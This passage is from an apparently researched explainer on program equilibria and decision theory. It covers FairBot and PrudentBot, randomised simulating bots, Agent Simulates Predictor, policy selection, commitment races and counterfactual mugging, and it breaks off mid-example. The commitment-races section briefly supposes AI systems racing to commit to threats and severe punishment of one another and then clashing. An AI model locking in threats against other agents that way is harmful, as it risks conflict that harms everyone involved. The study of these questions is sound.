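**Agents of rank 0.** Unlike PrudentBot, a modal agent that considers only how its rival treats it cannot reach mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with the agent. The agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because PA proves that both cooperate with it, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too. To separate the two, an agent has to consider how its rival treats some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

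### Do these programs maximise anything?

FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules, and as Duclaux and colleagues note of similar programs, the rules don't refer to payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave each player −100, two FairBots would still cooperate. One could therefore object that their cooperation is no evidence of what an agent should do to get a high payoff.

The usual reply is that the players are the authors, who choose programs to get high payoffs. With the payoffs used so far, a program in the left column earns the following against each rival:

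| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these four programs, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other three would. When all programs are allowed, FairBot and PrudentBot are still best replies to each other, because no program can get more than 2 against either. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that this pair is also a strong Nash equilibrium, in which the two players cannot both gain by switching together. Mutual defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation.

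This reply justifies the choice of program only against suitable rivals. PrudentBot's second check substitutes for a question about payoffs, and it can give the wrong answer. For example, a rival that defects only against DefectBot's exact text passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. A program that always defects but has different text from DefectBot would get 3 against the same rival.

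An agent that compares payoffs by proof isn't necessarily better off. Suppose modal UDT, using PA, plays against FairBot. It considers the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, and for each payoff tries defection before cooperation. By the level method, its moves are D, D, C, C at levels 0 to 3, while FairBot's are C, D, D, D, and neither agent's move changes at higher levels. Modal UDT therefore cooperates while FairBot defects, and gets 0. PA proves that cooperating yields 0 but doesn't prove any payoff for defecting, so modal UDT takes the only action with a provable payoff. The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't apply, because FairBot responds to what PA can prove about the agent as well as to the agent's move.

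The objection is stronger in other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whoever writes FairBot can decide in advance to look for mutual cooperation, but many games have several outcomes that both players prefer to conflict. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, but don't solve that problem. With three players, a program may also have to choose a partner. Suppose any two of the three can agree on how to divide a prize, and all three lose it if no two agree. A program that cooperates with whoever provably cooperates with it has no rule for choosing between the other two.

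## Can programs cooperate by running each other instead?

FairBot needs a proof about its rival, and for some programs proofs are hard to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network, which is much easier to run than to prove theorems about. Two programs that simply run each other never stop, but Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, showed that a little randomness ends the loop:

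```
def grounded_fair_bot(rival):
    with probability epsilon:
        return "C"
    return rival(grounded_fair_bot)
```

This program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise it runs its rival against itself and copies the rival's move.

### How the chain of simulations ends

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of returning C without starting another. The chain reaches *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

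The expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …, which equals 1/ε − 1. With ε at 0.01, it is 99. In Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026), Filan called this back-and-forth wasteful, and Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could draw the depth at random instead of making all the calls. With unlimited computing time, a programmer can make ε as small as they like, but if it is zero in both programs, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that it is enough for one program to have ε above zero.

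To see when two copies are in equilibrium, suppose a rival defects against ε-grounded FairBot with probability *q*. The program copies a defection with probability (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs used so far, defecting gains the rival 1 point, and a defection by ε-grounded FairBot costs the rival 2. The rival's average payoff is therefore

2 + *q* − 2(1 − ε)*q* = 2 − (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is at most 1/2, this is never more than 2, so nobody gains by switching. For example, a program that always defects gets 1.2 on average if ε is 0.1, but 2.2 if ε is 0.6. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's 2022 version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 4, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

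Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε, so it gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1.

### Strategies for repeated games

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit for tat's first move in a repeated game, when it cooperates because there is no earlier move to copy.

The same method works in other two-player games, for any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and responds to the resulting move as the strategy would. Two such programs in effect simulate a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and their actual moves are those of the last round. Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. For example, tit for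 tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round, and ε-grounded FairBot loses to one only when it cooperates without running its opponent.

Many strategies need a longer memory. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history. A program that follows it would have to run several simulations, as would one that tracks two rivals in a three-player game.

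But a program that simulates several others may never halt. Suppose each program in a three-player game stops at once with probability ε and otherwise runs both rivals. A run halts if it stops at once or if both its simulations halt, so the probability *h* that it halts satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is the actual probability. If ε is 0.1, *h* is 1/9, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9.

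In some three-player games, simulating one rival is enough for cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives everyone 1 point and a defector keeps 2. Each program can run one randomly chosen rival and copy its move, and this is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

This fails if a punisher has to know who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 points from one of them and give them to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell which of them to take points from, because player 2 may have been punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

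### Passing on the random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solved the halting problem for several simulations by controlling the randomness of the programs inside them. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and chooses which list to give the programs it runs.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.63, 0.41, 0.87, 0.05. The first number below ε is the fourth, so the program is in round 4 of the imagined game. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list from 0.05 onwards, which puts them in round 1, then from 0.87 onwards for round 2 and from 0.41 onwards for round 3. It now has the complete history of the first three rounds and responds as its repeated-game strategy would. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process ends at round 1.

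The programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their average running time is infinite, because the number of simulations multiplies with each round. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so the average becomes finite if the programs store and reuse the results.

If the players share one list of random numbers, their programs all simulate the same repeated game. A program can't distinguish the last round, which determines the actual payoffs, from an earlier one that others are simulating. Defecting may therefore lead to punishment later, as in an ordinary repeated game. Cooper and colleagues proved that for small enough ε, such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising jointly, as long as each player gets strictly more than their punishment level. These include nearly all the payoffs covered by the folk theorem, and additional ones where joint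 randomising helps.

Players who also have private random numbers can use them to hide their moves. In the interview, Oesterheld imagined a thief who randomly picks one of twenty resources to steal, when the others can stop the theft only if they know which one. The programs therefore treat any move that used private random numbers as hidden, and can punish it. By Rice's theorem, they can't determine in general whether a move depends on those numbers, so they check whether the rival's program read them.

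Programmers without a common source of random numbers could each write a random number into their program and have the programs combine them, much as in Kalai and colleagues' lotteries. But a number of finite length can generate only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible round. A program in that round could detect that no other program was simulating it and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that the amount of computation needed to generate all the lists would deter this. It would not deter programs that can compute without limit, but the possible gain from defecting also shrinks towards zero as the numbers get longer.

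### Three pirates without a shared list

If each program has only a private list, each simulates a different repeated game. Everyone may be punishing a defector in one program's simulation while everyone is cooperating in another's, so the programs may fail to punish together.

Cooper and colleagues show the effect with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves cooperators with nothing, though if all three defect, the third pirate gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but two enforce a split that gives everyone 9. The other two pirates can therefore hold the first to 9 only if both hire lawyers. Since 10 is more than 9, the folk theorem allows cooperation, and programs with a shared list can sustain it.

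With private lists, pirate 1 can gain by defecting with probability 3/4. She finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below 3/4. When pirate 2 simulates her using his own list, that next number is the same in every imagined round. He therefore sees her defect in all of them or none, and misses the deviation a quarter of the time. Pirate 3 also misses it a quarter of the time, independently of pirate 2.

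If each of them hires a lawyer when it sees her defect, both do so with probability 9/16, in which case she gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, or 13 on average. Her overall average is 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, she averages about 10.66. Both averages are more than 10, so these programs can't sustain full cooperation.

Private lists are enough when punishments add up separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, so it doesn't matter whether two moves coincide. Cooper and colleagues proved that in every such game, programs with private lists can sustain any payoffs that players can get by randomising independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than their punishment level. These include the 2.4 and 1.2 that two copies of `unequal` get. In the game where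 player 1 can only impose fines, a defector gains 5 and loses 3 to each of two punishments, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

### What any simulating program can sustain

Other simulating programs can sometimes do better. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. If both players use the programs above with private lists, they can't sustain the outcome where player 1 sends the $3 and player 2 returns $4.

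But player 2 could submit a program that always returns $4, and player 1 a program that runs player 2's twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4. If player 2 switched to keeping the money with probability *q*, the average payoff would be

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than 2. One test would not be enough, because player 2 could then get $2.25 on average by keeping the money a quarter of the time. Player 1 can repeat the test safely because player 2's program doesn't run anyone.

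No such design helps the pirates. Cooper and colleagues considered all programs that use a rival's source only to run it, and run it only against programs of the same kind. Without the second condition, a program could learn about its rival's text by running the rival against a program that compares texts. The programs must also halt no matter what moves the others make.

Each program's random numbers determine how deep its simulations go. If a pirate defects only from a certain depth on, the others can detect it only by simulating at least one level deeper. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects from there on. To deter her, pirate 2 must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. He could then defect at that depth, and to deter him, pirate 1 must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But *t* is the greatest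 depth she reaches with that probability, so they can't both be deterred.

Programs that compare texts can sustain the pirates' cooperation even with private lists, because the comparison doesn't depend on random numbers. For two-player games with private lists, nobody has yet determined exactly what simulating programs can sustain.

### When a simulating program meets a proving one

ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved in 2022. Let P be the sentence "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying. PA can carry out this argument by treating the random choice as a string of input bits and checking both cases. It therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. There is no loop, because FairBot doesn't run its rival, although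 the simulating program needs access to FairBot's halting oracle to run it.

Another program, by Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my rival cooperates". Against ε-grounded FairBot, that conditional follows directly from the source code, without Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot checks that its rival defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot fails this check because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against it. For the same check, Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires only a proof that the rival defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε.

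With this change, any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium, if ε is small enough for the payoffs.

### A rival that always cooperates

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot proves that the rival cooperates, while ε-grounded FairBot observes this by simulating the rival. Neither program determines whether the rival would still have cooperated if the program itself had defected.

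A simulating program could borrow PrudentBot's test by also running the rival against DefectBot, and copy cooperation only if the rival defects there. If it runs the test only once, two copies cooperate with probability *c*, where *c* = ε + (1 − ε)²*c*, so *c* is 1/(2 − ε), only slightly more than half. Each copy rarely fails the test, but a long chain of simulations contains many tests. The program can fix this by running the test twice and accepting the rival if it defects at least once, which brings *c* close to 1 for small ε.

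Even a reliable test of this kind may not show how a rival will treat the program running the test, because the rival can read each opponent's source and respond differently. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, considers a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot. A rival can exploit it by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input. The post then considers a second program, which edits the rival's source by replacing every call to the second program with C, then checks whether the rival could still defect. This program correctly accepts ε-grounded FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other because neither contains a call to replace.

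Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad it is to cooperate with CooperateBot. A strategic author might choose at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one tests how its rival treats the program before it. A player that meets CooperateBot may therefore be in one of these tests, where defecting would make the testing program defect against it. A rock with "cooperate" written on it is different, because nobody is likely to be simulating how the player treats it. The right response therefore depends on who or what produced the rival, as well as on its code.

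### What counts as robust

Programs that use simulation or proofs are meant to be more robust than CliqueBot, but Oesterheld said in the interview that "robust program equilibrium" is still an intuitive idea, not a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. A game theorist who saw the 2024 paper at a conference found this strange.

Part of the idea is that programs should respond to their rivals' behaviour, not their text. This rules out CliqueBot but doesn't settle how differently written programs should treat each other. Filan pointed out that two versions of CliqueBot with slightly different text also behave differently, because each cooperates only with its own copies. A rule that programs with identical behaviour must be treated equally therefore doesn't require these two to cooperate.

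The newer simulating programs also need some coordination between their authors. If the authors choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their play no longer corresponds exactly to one repeated game. If the programs use different lists of random numbers, they lose the advantages of a shared list.

Robustness should presumably also cover small differences in behaviour, but Oesterheld considers it unclear how a program should treat a rival that cooperates 95% of the time. ε-grounded FairBot defects against that rival slightly less than 5% of the time. FairBot always defects, because it can't prove that the rival will cooperate. A simulating program that follows grim trigger usually defects if ε is small, because a single defection in the simulated history is enough to make it defect. All three can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, so the equilibrium condition alone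 doesn't determine which response is best.

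## Can knowing more than the other side leave an agent worse off?

An agent facing nature can't end up worse off by learning a fact if learning it uses no resources, since it can ignore the fact. But when another program can read the agent's code, knowing more can hurt the agent, because the other program may be able to prove that the agent will learn something and act on it, and respond to that before the agent has done anything.

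### A predictor that the agent can see through

The standard example comes from Gary Drescher, and Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in May 2011 under the name "Agent Simulates Predictor". It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end but can reason about it. The agent can run the predictor's program and see what it predicts.

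An agent that does so learns what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can work out from the source code, without following this calculation in detail, that the agent will run the predictor and then take both boxes whatever it finds. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily see what the program will do.

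This predictor reached its answer by reasoning about the agent, and would have filled the box for the one-line program. One reader objected that it might as well be a rock with "both boxes" written on it, since its answer is fixed and the agent is right to treat it that way. The rock differs because it would give the same answer about every program.

### More proofs against stronger axioms

In Slepnev's formal version, described in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof in PA, however long. Omega can only search proofs up to some large length *N*, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The agent works like modal UDT, starting its search with the highest payoff, $1,001,000. Omega fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone.

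Omega's search is finite, so PA can prove the result of the search from a complete record of it. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff PA can prove for any action is the $1,000 from taking both, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent behaves this way, so Omega finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

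The result changes if the two programs exchange their methods. Suppose Omega can check for PA proofs of any length, while the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*. The agent can no longer trace what Omega does, but ZFC has a short proof that Omega will be right:

- If PA proves that the agent takes only the closed box, then the agent does so, because PA is sound.
- If the agent takes only the closed box, then PA proves it, because the agent's run is finite and a record of it is a proof.

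The agent can therefore prove that taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000. It takes only that box, which Omega has filled, and receives a thousand times as much as it would if it could still trace the predictor.

Stronger axioms would not help the losing agent. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, which arguably leaves the agent with no reason to trust Omega's predictions. But suppose the agent used a sound system that also proves ZFC sound. It could still prove the result of Omega's finite search, and would still take both boxes if the closed one were full. Since ZFC is sound, Omega can't have proved that the agent takes only the closed box, so that box is empty and the agent gets $1,000 as before.

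The problem also arises without the limit *N*. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea by Jessica Taylor, removes the limit. One program uses an ordinary halting oracle to check for proofs in ZFC, and the other uses a level-2 oracle to check for proofs in PA with extra axioms. These axioms are all the true statements of the form "every number has property φ", where a finite calculation can check φ for any given number. They include every true statement that a particular program never halts, so this system can settle any question that an ordinary halting oracle can answer.

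If Omega has the level-2 oracle, the agent cannot work out Omega's answer but can prove that the answer will be correct, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. If the agent has the level-2 oracle instead, it can work out what Omega has done. It then takes both boxes, as Omega proved in ZFC that it would, and gets $1,000.

### Finishing before the predictor gives up

In the limited predictor problem, a variant from 2012, a simpler predictor runs the agent for *N* steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. The agent therefore has to make the right choice within *N* steps.

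This is easy with a halting oracle. The oracle does each long search in a single step, so the agent's own program is short and provably finishes within some fixed number of steps. If *N* is higher than that number, the agent can prove that the predictor will predict it correctly, and it takes only the closed box.

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for the proof itself, and for most values of *N* it can't finish in time. The predictor's source code must contain *N*. If *N* is large and has no pattern that allows a shorter description, writing it takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. A proof about the world has to include the world's source, so it is at least that long. There are about *N* strings of log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so an exhaustive search uses up its *N* steps before it reaches the proof.

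The agent can succeed if *N* is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, because the proof can then be short too. The 2012 solution is a program that can reason about its own running time. It proves statements of the form "if I return action A within T steps, the payoff is U", and then returns A within T steps. In one version, its running time grows as a double exponential of the proof's length, so it succeeds if *N* is a triple exponential.

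This doesn't solve Drescher's problem, where the agent loses by using what it knows, not by being slow. One reader of the 2011 post suggested letting proofs refer to their own length. The agent might then prove that relying on any proof above a certain length leads to only $1,000, and so rely on a shorter one. The reply was that the agent could well prove this, but its program had no way to act on it. It would need a rule for setting aside a valid proof it has already found.

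### Deciding before looking

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives such a rule. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that determines how the agent responds to the inductor's later results. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy.

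In Drescher's problem, the agent chooses its policy while it is still uncertain what the predictor will do. The predictor can work through this short early stage, so it knows the policy and fills the box accordingly. At that stage, "take only the closed box, whatever I find out later" is worth about $1,000,000 and "take both" is worth about $1,000, so the agent chooses the first policy. Later it can run the predictor, see that the box is full, and still decline the other $1,000.

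The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to probabilities. Suppose it fills the closed box if the agent takes only that box with a probability of at least 95%. The agent can then take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which raises its average payoff to nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, each percentage point adds $10,000 to the closed box. Taking both boxes earns only $1,000 extra, so the agent should always take only the closed box.

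*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* itself calls the method a dirty trick, because the result depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are close to arbitrary and may lead to a bad policy. If it chooses too late, it already knows what the predictor will do and takes both boxes. There is no general rule for finding a moment in between. Unlimited computing time doesn't provide one, since the agent has to decide from a calculation it deliberately cut short.

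### Whether the problem is fair

The opening post of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a 2019 discussion, leans toward the view that no decision theory should have to handle this problem. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem only the decision matters, but here the predictor can only predict agents below a certain complexity, so how an agent reaches its decision matters too. In Slepnev's formal version, a program that took only the closed box for reasons too long for Omega's search would find the box empty, while the one-line program finds it full. The problem is therefore not extensional, and the optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't apply to it.

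One participant had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The participant agreed that this problem fits none of them, and had found no suitable class for programs without oracles.

Another reply was to imagine a long series of these problems, each with enough additional computing power for both sides to work out everything that happened earlier. A predictor that learns from experience will eventually predict any agent that follows a consistent policy, whatever its source code looks like, so in the long run only the policy matters. By that standard the problem is fair. This is a good argument for repeated play, but `world()` may contain only one prediction, in which case the predictor can learn only from the code.

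Another participant saw little point in excluding a problem that a decision theory might solve without doing worse on other problems, especially one that seems to capture something about real bargaining.

### Chicken between programs

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game that shows the link with bargaining most clearly. Two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers total at most 10, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. The stronger player can predict the weaker one perfectly, and the weaker player knows this. The weaker player can name 9. The stronger player foresees this, and its best response is to name 1.

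The same thing happens in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Consider these two programs:

```
def hawk_bot(rival):
    return "straight"

def best_responder(rival):
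    if rival(best_responder) == "straight":
        return "swerve"
    return "straight"
```

HawkBot goes straight without reading its rival's code. The best responder runs its rival's code and plays the best reply. When the two meet, the best responder finds that HawkBot goes straight, so it swerves. HawkBot gets 3 and the best responder gets 1, although only the best responder predicted its rival's move.

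An author who expects to meet a best responder should therefore submit HawkBot. If both authors think this way, both programs go straight and both get 0. Two best responders simulate each other forever, and if the rules treat a program that never stops as having swerved, each gets 2. The choice between the two programs then has the same payoffs as Chicken, with HawkBot in place of "straight" and the best responder in place of "swerve".

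A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) took this reasoning a step further, noting that both swerving for HawkBot and going straight against it seem wrong. If rivals predict that a program will swerve, they will send HawkBot, but if the program goes straight, it crashes.

Another commenter proposed a compromise, similar to yielding only some of the time to an unfair demand, in which the program goes straight against HawkBot just often enough to make HawkBot a bad choice. With the payoffs above, suppose the program swerves against any rival that will also swerve, so that each gets 2 points. Against HawkBot it goes straight with probability *p*, so HawkBot gets 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 2 if *p* is above 1/3. With *p* just above 1/3, the program averages slightly less than 2/3 against HawkBot, instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving. If the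 other author never considered how rivals would respond, the program loses these points without any benefit.

### Logical time

HawkBot wins without moving first in the usual sense. Both programs' texts exist before either runs, and neither driver sees the other's move. Some decision theorists say that HawkBot moves earlier in "logical time", in which one computation comes before another if the second depends on the result of the first. For example, a chess player may imagine moving a bishop, see that this loses in several moves, and move something else. The imagined game comes before the actual move in logical time because the actual move depends on how the imagined game turned out.

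An agent that predicts another is trying to come logically after it. Coming later helps in matching pennies, where each player wants to respond to the other's coin. In Chicken, coming earlier is better because the other player then has to respond. In a Nash equilibrium, it is as though each player came after the other.

In a simple model, one statement comes before another if its shortest proof is shorter. In Drescher's problem this ordering depends on which axioms the program uses. The agent works in PA, where the natural proof about Omega is a record of Omega's finite search and contains nothing about what the agent goes on to do. The agent therefore treats Omega's answer as an earlier fact that it cannot influence. Omega uses stronger axioms, which give it a short proof of what the agent does, so the agent's action comes before Omega's answer. Each comes before the other in one of the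 two orderings, but the agent's axioms are too weak for it to notice this loop.

For logical inductors the two orderings are roughly the same, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. A weak inductor can still predict a stronger one fairly well by observing how similar agents behaved in similar problems, but it can be wrong, because it could only be certain by running the stronger inductor's program.

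Logical time is still an informal idea, and it doesn't by itself determine what an agent should do. It needs an account of which mathematical facts depend on which others, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when several agents all want to be logically first. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, and so ignore, for example, whether a threat led to their present situation. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to, since anything it learns might lead it to yield.

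An agent also needs to learn about the others to commit wisely. The race pushes it to commit sooner, when it understands less about the game and the other players. In Chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Agents with good intentions may do equal harm. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to resist bullies and punish them severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and neither can back down.

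A delay before commitments become binding would help in some cases. During the delay, each side could see what the other had committed to and withdraw if the two commitments clashed. But the two sides might then race to commit to never withdrawing.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that even updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything, face the same conflict in another form. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they can exploit this. Ignoring that information prevents such exploitation, but the agent may then crash into another that reasoned the same way.

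Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which facts its later actions should depend on. That decision depends on its initial beliefs. Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may choose incompatible policies, and neither can discover this in advance without letting its policy depend on the other's.

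The two also disagreed about whether sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way out. In the author's view, greater intelligence makes it easier to solve tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself, because the copy improves as well. Reaching a good agreement may be similar, since smarter agents are better both at finding ways to cooperate and at getting a larger share. The comparison shows that intelligence might not be enough, but it doesn't show which of the two abilities grows faster.

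The question is still open. A forum post from April 2025 is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, such as the renegotiation clauses described earlier.

### A bet on a digit of π

Updateless agents choose as though they had not yet learned certain facts. The usual argument for choosing this way uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

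The agent gains nothing by paying now. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth an expected $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that expected to meet Omega would therefore want to make sure it would pay.

Now suppose Omega announces that it will use the 10,000th decimal digit of π instead of a coin, with even for tails and odd for heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100. An agent that can't calculate the digit might consider odd and even equally likely and, as with the coin, expect a policy of paying to earn $4,950 on average. An agent with unlimited computing time can calculate that the digit is even and could not have been odd.

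The main argument for paying is consistency. Suppose an agent is willing to bet on digits it hasn't calculated yet, as it would on a coin. Before calculating this digit, it would want its later self to pay. If it will refuse after calculating, it has a reason to rewrite its own code now. To avoid this, it needs a fixed set of initial probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using to choose policies. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that the agent would then have to pay even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

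The argument is weaker for an agent that computes without limit. If it evaluates every digit before it considers any policy, it has no earlier stage at which it preferred to pay. Someone would have to program such a stage into it, as is done in policy selection.

Another argument for paying doesn't rely on uncertainty about mathematics. If Omega chooses the position of the digit at random, the choice works like a coin flip, since about half the digits of π are odd. An author who writes an agent without knowing which position Omega will choose should make it pay, because the author doesn't know which world the agent will face. A commenter on *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* similarly thought that what matters is whether the agent can trust that Omega didn't work out the digit before proposing the bet and really would have paid, not how hard the digit is to calculate.

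### What would the agent have done if the digit were odd?

The thought experiment requires Omega to know what the agent would do in a situation that is mathematically impossible. Written as a program, the bet might look like this:

```
def world():
    answer = agent("the digit is even")
    if digit_of_pi(10000) is even:
        return -100 if answer == "pay" else 0
    return 10000 if answer == "pay" else 0
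```

The digit is even, so the last line never runs. An agent that pays gets −$100 and one that refuses gets $0. If the goal is to make `world()` return as much as possible, the agent should refuse.

With 10,001 in place of 10,000, the digit is 5, which is odd, and an agent that pays gets $10,000. An agent that can calculate does best in both worlds. In the one where the message is true, it refuses and gets $0, while an agent that always pays loses $100. In the other, it recognises that the message is false, concludes that Omega must be testing it, and promises to pay, so it gets $10,000, the same as an agent that always pays.

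To prevent this, Omega would have to find out what the agent would do if the agent had itself checked the digit and found it even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that this question has no answer when the digit is odd, because an agent that checked would find that it was odd. Omega could ask what the agent would do if its checking procedure malfunctioned, but that is a different question.

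Omega might instead edit the agent's code. If the agent contains a call to `digit_of_pi(10001)`, Omega can replace the call with an even number and run the edited code. An agent that pays only when it calculates that the digit is odd would then refuse, and Omega would give it nothing. This makes the problem well defined for that agent, but it has the same weakness as substituting actions for `agent()`, since the agent may calculate the digit in some other way.

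An agent that searches for proofs may have no single call to replace. If Omega adds the axiom "the 10,001st digit of π is even", the agent can also prove that the digit is odd, and from that contradiction it can prove anything. What it does next depends on which proof it finds first. A commenter concluded that the answer depends on how Omega is programmed, and that an agent that knew Omega's code would want to rewrite itself to give whatever answer that version of Omega rewards. Since different versions could reward different answers, every agent would want to rewrite itself in at least one of these problems.

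### No earlier self to consult

Even if we could settle what Omega should ask, an updateless agent would still need to know what it believed before it did any mathematics. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* argues that there is no good account of those beliefs, and calls the obstacle "no updatelessness for computations".

In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10, and a predictor is much more powerful than the agent. The agent knows a bit that the predictor doesn't know yet and considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1 and the predictor expects the agent to take the $5 whenever the bit is 0, the agent also gets a large reward.

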